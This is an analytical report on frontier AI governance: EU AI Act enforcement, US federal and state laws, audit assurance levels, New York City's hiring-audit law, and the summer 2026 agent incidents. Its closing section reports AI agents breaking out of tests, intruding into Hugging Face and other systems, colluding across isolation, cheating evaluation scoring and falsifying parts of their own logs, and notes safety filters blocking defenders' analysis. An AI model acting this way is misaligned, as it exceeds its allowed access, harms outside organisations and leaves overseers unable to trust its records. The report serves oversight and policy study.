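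The company may not impose restrictions that would substantially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. AISI has no such rights. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface.

The regulation also addresses the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they examine. The Commission, not the developer, appoints the outside experts who evaluate a model, and it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with that developer or any other in at least the previous twelve months.

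The Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. The risk alone is not enough, although a company that releases a dangerous model without reducing the risk has probably breached Article 55. Before imposing a fine, however, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

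The British company whose model broke into a practice network three weeks before release would have to describe the finding in its report to the AI Office if it planned to sell the model in the EU and had signed the code. The Office could then ask for the weights, have its own experts repeat the test, and block the release if the company ignored a serious risk. Whether the Office could do all that in three weeks depends on its staff.

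### The AI Office's staff and first requests

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. An AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gives a total of about 125. The safety team of 38 is much smaller than AISI's technical staff of more than 100, although it has to supervise every frontier developer that sells in the EU. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

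The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. They can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model themselves. The members, who include Yoshua Bengio, have expertise that the Office probably could not hire. But according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most of them work in academia, so they are unlikely to be available full-time when a company is about to release a model.

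AFP reported that the EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. AISI had received the same model by consent within days. The Commission did not yet have its legal powers when Mythos came out in April, but a European right of access will still be hard to use if the US government forbids the company to comply.

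The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers of advanced models how they secured their models, used outside evaluators, and monitored the models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the dialogues.

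The second set suggests that a duty without a penalty is easy to ignore, since those companies had a year to publish a summary. Some may not have been required to publish one yet, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By November the Office was analysing the replies and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that summer's incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urged EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced and that the Commission follows up its questions with stronger measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

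### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of frontier models to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the reporting requirement into a statute, so he could end it without congressional approval.

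The American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test models before release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems.

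The institute's emphasis changed along with its name, but it had always depended on companies' consent. Like AISI, CAISI has no statutory power to stop a release.

### The dispute over state laws

With no federal statute, the states became the main source of binding rules. Many technology companies and the Trump administration wanted Congress to pre-empt, or override, those rules. The first large attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

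The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts the main steps. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override conflicting state rules.

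None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. His claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order directs federal officials and does not repeal state laws. Courts decide whether an existing federal statute overrides a particular state law.

White House pressure can still work without legal force. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, so the dispute was not simply partisan.

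Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed replacing this restriction with federal minimum standards that would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

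Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told a panel that day that companies needed one consistent standard in all 50 states. Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has a good argument for a national law, since a model can reach customers in every state on the same day, but it is a much weaker argument for suspending state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

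### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

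Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up similar to California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text closer to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the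 developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
| Access to models | The Commission can require it, including weights | None | None |
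| Incident reporting | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Date in force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

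### Compute thresholds

All three laws use training computation to decide which models matter, and critics object that such thresholds quickly become outdated. DeepSeek's R1 is a good example. Its base model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones, yet Bengio thought R1 important enough to mention alongside o3. The later training that turned the base model into a reasoning model would probably not have raised the total to the EU threshold.

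The best defence of a compute threshold is that a company can calculate whether a model will cross it before training begins. A threshold based on hacking ability would be closer to the danger, but nobody could apply it until the model existed and had been properly tested. The EU's threshold is also easier to correct. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it. It can also change the number without new legislation (European Commission, 2025). In California, a state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but legislators have to pass them. The objection to compute thresholds is therefore stronger against the state laws.

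### Reporting is not control

A second objection is that a company can report a danger accurately and still release the model. This is true of the two state laws. A developer that published a weak framework in California and followed it would comply with the law. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

Reporting still has some value. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who report a published claim they know is untrue now have legal protection. Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than only a promise.

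California's narrow definition of an incident is a more serious problem. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped from a test, broke into a company's network and copied customer records without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state, unless the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Newsom's panel proposed shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but that would not help with incidents outside the definition.

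The EU has more control on paper, but according to the open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, such as their computation use and evaluation results. The Commission can demand the evidence only once it suspects something. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

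### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warned that testing therefore falls outside the current rules. The Commission replied that it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, AFP reported.

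The Commission also maintains that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on this and calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market.

The Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that a company later sells in Europe, because by then the Commission can ask what the company did during training. It is harder to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write code or do AI research. Such a model might be the most capable in existence and never reach the European market.

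California's weaker law is clearer about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The office cannot stop the company from using the model, but it should at least know about the risks.

### What compliance costs

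Schruers's association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025, rather than the cost of SB 53 alone.

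SB 53 probably adds only a modest cost for the companies it mainly affects, because most of them already had a safety framework and published system cards before the law required it. Schruers is more persuasive in arguing that small businesses may withdraw from a state when its rules become too complicated, though neither state law requires reports from a start-up that cannot afford a 10^26-operation training run.

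The cost argument is stronger in the EU, where the basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP and apply to much smaller developers. A university spin-off with a small language model may have to document it and summarise its training data, although an open-source licence removes some of the work. These duties mainly benefit copyright holders and companies that build on the model, and do little to prevent a cyberattack, so legislators could lighten them for small developers without weakening Article 55.

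### What was enforceable during 2025

Very little of this law was enforceable in 2025. The American reporting rule ended in January, and neither state law was in force that year. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and Governor Hochul did not sign New York's until the last two weeks of December 2025. Courts and regulators could still apply general laws on privacy, fraud, negligence and hacking, but no American official could enforce a rule written specifically for frontier models.

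In Europe, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but without penalties for the rest of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so Article 55 applied to it immediately. If OpenAI had skipped the required risk assessment, the AI Office could have complained but could not have fined it or ordered a recall. Earlier models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had two more years to comply. The Office also did not have its expert panel yet. MLex reported that it was taking applications until mid-September.

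The law changed some behaviour before anyone could enforce it. Most of the leading developers signed the code, and the Commission says the AI Office received information from providers and discussed their risk assessments with them. The companies knew that fines were coming, which gave them a reason to cooperate that purely voluntary commitments had never given them. If a breach continued past August 2026, the Commission would also have five years from the day it ended to impose a fine.

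## Independent audit and assurance, 2023 to 2026

The AI Office still gets much of its information about frontier models from the developers' own reports. Other industries usually check such reports through independent audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing auditing grow. But the paper's account of what an audit can and cannot establish is the most detailed so far.

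### What makes a test an audit

Developers know their own models best, so their tests may be technically excellent. An audit differs from these tests because it has criteria the developer cannot change afterwards, enough access to check the developer's claims, an auditor who is free to report the findings, and someone who will act on the report.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and register them, along with their questions, before they start. For example, if a developer claims that its model gives amateurs no useful help with hacking a hospital, the auditor should decide in advance what would disprove this, such as an amateur completing a set attack within a week. If she decides after seeing the results, she could persuade herself that the model had passed when it had narrowly failed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed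 on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, so Heikkilä's complaint at the 2024 summit was still largely true.

Evaluators often lack the freedom to report, too. They and developers usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and record its objections, but leave the conclusions to the auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors already do in some cases.

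Someone with power over the developer, such as a regulator, a board of directors, an insurer or a large customer, also has to read the report and respond to it.

### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send prompts to the model through the same interface as any customer and read the answers. This is good for finding problems, such as the ability to write a working attack. But if the tester finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have written poor prompts.

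With grey-box access, auditors can see part of a model's internal workings and switch off its safeguards. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its weights. They also need company records and interviews with staff, because testing a model cannot reveal that a manager overruled the safety team.

Brundage and colleagues combine these forms of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

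| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box, with some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to elicit, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
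| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreement even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

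They consider the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

The lower levels mostly cover individual systems, so an accurate audit can still give a wrong picture of the company as a whole. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled but not examine the version staff use internally, which has fewer restrictions and access to more tools. The company might also loosen a filter or add a tool the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

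A shortage of evaluators is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Even several million dollars a year is a small sum for a leading developer, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and universal audits at the highest levels would need many more.

### New York City's audit law

New York City required audits of hiring software before anyone required them for frontier models. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023. Employers that use software to help them choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post the results on their websites and notify applicants.

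The central calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not require any particular result.

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

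Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether an ordinary applicant could find the audit results. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the findings may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. But other researchers also found few audits, 19 in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

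This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some had no such software. Others could decide that the law did not apply to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

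Employers also had a good reason not to publish. A poor impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them, although the study cannot prove this.

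The law also places its duties on employers, who are poorly placed to arrange a technical audit. Most lease their hiring software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. The comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined records and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer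 that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and a civil liberties group had compiled of employers with published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. So the department was checking employers that had tried to comply, and would not have found any that had ignored the law.

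The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the violations the comptroller had identified. Rejected applicants seldom know what software assessed them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

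Compulsory audits could still be useful despite the faults in New York's law. The law gave the public some information about hiring software that it would not otherwise have had, and better drafting could fix several of those faults. A frontier audit law could cover developers directly and require auditors to send reports to a regulator, so that a company could not keep an unfavourable audit to itself.

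### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has not made frontier audits compulsory, but it wants a larger and better market for them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. Ministers hope the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of the market, so these figures are a poor measure of Britain's capacity to audit a frontier model.

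In this market, a company that wants assurance chooses and pays its own provider, but may have trouble judging what it is buying. None of the existing certificates for AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. Providers also reported difficulty finding people who understood machine learning, law, governance and standards, and said that clients often withheld information the providers needed.

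Officials considered three ways to improve quality:

- certifying or registering the individuals who do the work
- certifying the methods they use, such as a procedure for bias audits
- accrediting the firms that employ them

They chose to start with individuals because they considered the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist and would make the method harder to update. Those are sensible reasons for delay, but a qualified auditor can still lack access to the model and depend on the client for her next contract.

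The government is working mainly through a consortium, which launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a framework of the skills each role requires, and identify the information auditors need from clients. A certification scheme could follow, probably beginning with AI auditors. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) acknowledges that practitioners had been "largely piecing it together themselves", without an agreed skills framework, clear career paths or a professional body.

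techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which speaks for companies that build, buy and deploy AI. Those companies know what makes an audit practical, but some of them are also the ones auditors will examine. If they persuade the consortium to set low expectations for access, the code of ethics will not make up for it.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund, about a sixth of AISI's annual budget, for new assurance methods, including ways to deal with the risks of highly capable systems. techUK's *One year on* event reviewed the roadmap on 28 September 2026. By then the consortium had existed for less than four months, and its first-year tasks were not due until the middle of 2027. Even if it finishes them on time, the resulting guidance will not be binding on auditors or their clients.

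### The American route in 2026

American policymakers have moved closer to requiring audits of the developers themselves. In Illinois, SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's security procedures or how it decides on releases. It is less suited to models, since a developer may release several in a year. If the developer hires the auditor, as employers do in New York City, the law will produce more audits but leave auditors just as dependent on their clients.

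Two California measures deal more with the auditors. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors, which would at least let the public know who they are. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate in its defence if sued over an injury, which would have given companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily. But if developers can choose among several approved bodies and pay the one they pick, the bodies may compete to be the least demanding. Having state officials assign the auditors, as Governor Newsom's panel proposed, would avoid this problem.

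President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The voluntary accord has no legal force, so a company that picks a lenient auditor, or none, faces no penalty under it.

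Earlier that month, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Embedding evaluators could be the most useful of the American measures in the short term, because an evaluator inside the company can ask why a test changed or sit in on a release decision, which someone with only a customer's access cannot do. However, the company decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement. At AAL-3, the auditor has authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company pays her.

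Organisations that assess frontier AI currently generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access to the next model, as AISI does.

### Whether a market can supply independence

The best argument for private auditors is that they can hire specialists and change their methods faster than most governments can. Brundage and colleagues add that a government that regulates, buys and audits AI would hold a great deal of power. AISI recruited excellent testers, but the White House could still interrupt their work.

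A private auditor's reputation is also worth money. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, has built a business on certification because customers avoid products without a trusted mark. An auditor who approved a model shortly before it caused a disaster might never be hired again.

But this discipline works best when failures are frequent and easy to trace, as when a faulty toaster catches fire. A model with a rare and catastrophic flaw may behave well for years while its lenient auditor collects fees. Financial auditing has had centuries to develop professional norms, yet auditors still failed to stop enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its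 own work.

Auditors of frontier AI have few potential clients, which makes it hard to stay independent. Under rules in other fields, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm with six clients paying equal fees would get nearly 17% from each. The firm could add customers outside frontier AI, but selling consulting to the same developers would create another conflict. Many of the people who understand these models best also hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors, and public disclosure of the terms of each audit.

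Those measures would reduce the pressure on auditors, but removing its source requires someone other than the developer to pay. Insurers could do so, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some already exclude harm from AI from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to worry about damage beyond the limit of its cover, which the worst AI disasters would exceed. A levy on the whole industry would avoid that problem, and the money could go into a fund run by a regulator or an independent body.

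Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy looks the most promising for frontier AI, provided the body that collects it also appoints the auditors. If developers paid into a common fund but chose their own auditors, strict auditors could still lose business. The European Commission already appoints the experts for its own evaluations, a rule that other regulators could copy.

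Auditors also need someone to check their work. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their audits and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. New York City's experience supports their proposal. The comptroller found possible problems in published audits that the responsible agency had missed, including auditors who may not have been independent.

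## The summer 2026 incidents as a test of oversight

In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test or in training had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for AI, later said there had been incidents at other companies too. Before these disclosures, most of the evidence about oversight of frontier AI came from simulated attacks, published policies and powers that nobody had used. The intrusions were real, so it is possible to check who noticed them, whom the companies told, and who could have stopped them.

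### Who noticed, and when others found out

| Case | Date of access | Who discovered it, and when the company knew | When the victim or a government heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
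| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Anthropic, in a review of its past tests, by 30 July | The European Commission heard before the public did | 30 July |
| A Medicare portal in Australia (OpenAI's agents) | 18 June | OpenAI knew by 10 September at the latest | The Australian government heard on 10 September | By 19 October |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified the attackers, based on a presentation the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during its investigation, and realized that its own agents were the attackers when it learned that the credentials were already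 invalid. It told the public the next day.

Hugging Face had to do much of the early investigation alone. OpenAI did not say in its first announcement what data its agents had accessed or for how long. According to The Record, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters, which exist to stop hackers, blocked some of the work.

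After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached real organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The tests went back to April, so up to three months had passed before Anthropic found them. KultureGeek reports that a configuration mistake at Irregular, the security firm running the tests, gave the models real internet access. Hiring an outside evaluator can make a company's conclusions more credible, but it also adds another place where containment can fail.

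### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI could have stopped its agents earlier, and it lists the missed chances in its technical report. By 26 May one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July a second alert led investigators to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, made repairs, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were out on the internet again on 8 July, and the compromise of Hugging Face began on 11 July.

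Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act does more to weaken the case for self-governance, because a company's great advantage over a regulator is that it already has the information. OpenAI had the information, but says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also says that safeguards it already used on its public products, but had not applied to its own research, would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

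OpenAI did warn one outsider before the attack. On 6 July it told JFrog about a flaw its agents had found in JFrog's software. Security engineers customarily warn manufacturers about flaws, but there was no equally settled custom of warning a government that agents had broken out of a test. That warning would have been more useful to the organisations the agents went on to attack.

### The 84 days before Australia heard

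The longest delay in the table is in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September, far beyond California's 15-day reporting limit.

A stricter reporting deadline might not have helped much, because the clock normally starts only when the company discovers the incident. The 84 days include the time before OpenAI noticed the access and any time it then took to tell the government. If OpenAI discovered the access on 9 September, it would have met even the 48-hour limit that Newsom's panel proposed. Discovering such access sooner requires better monitoring, or a duty to search old records after a similar incident is discovered. Anthropic did such a search voluntarily.

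By 10 September, OpenAI had briefed the European Commission on its Hugging Face incident, presented it at a conference and published its technical report. The Medicare access happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught that access at the time, it would have had another reason to stop the evaluations. Late notice also makes it harder for a victim to investigate, because an agency notified after 12 weeks may have deleted the logs it needs.

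### What METR was able to examine

OpenAI asked METR to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of any of these cases. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data.

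They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked so that they could cheat it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

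The transcripts were hard to use as evidence. They were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. But most plans for oversight depend on logs, and investigators of future incidents can't assume that an agent's log is accurate.

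Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official range as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July onwards, so the difference matters little in practice. The scope excluded the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why its staff let the evaluations continue.

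METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also admits that its staff worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but an investigator with the power to compel access would have had less reason to worry.

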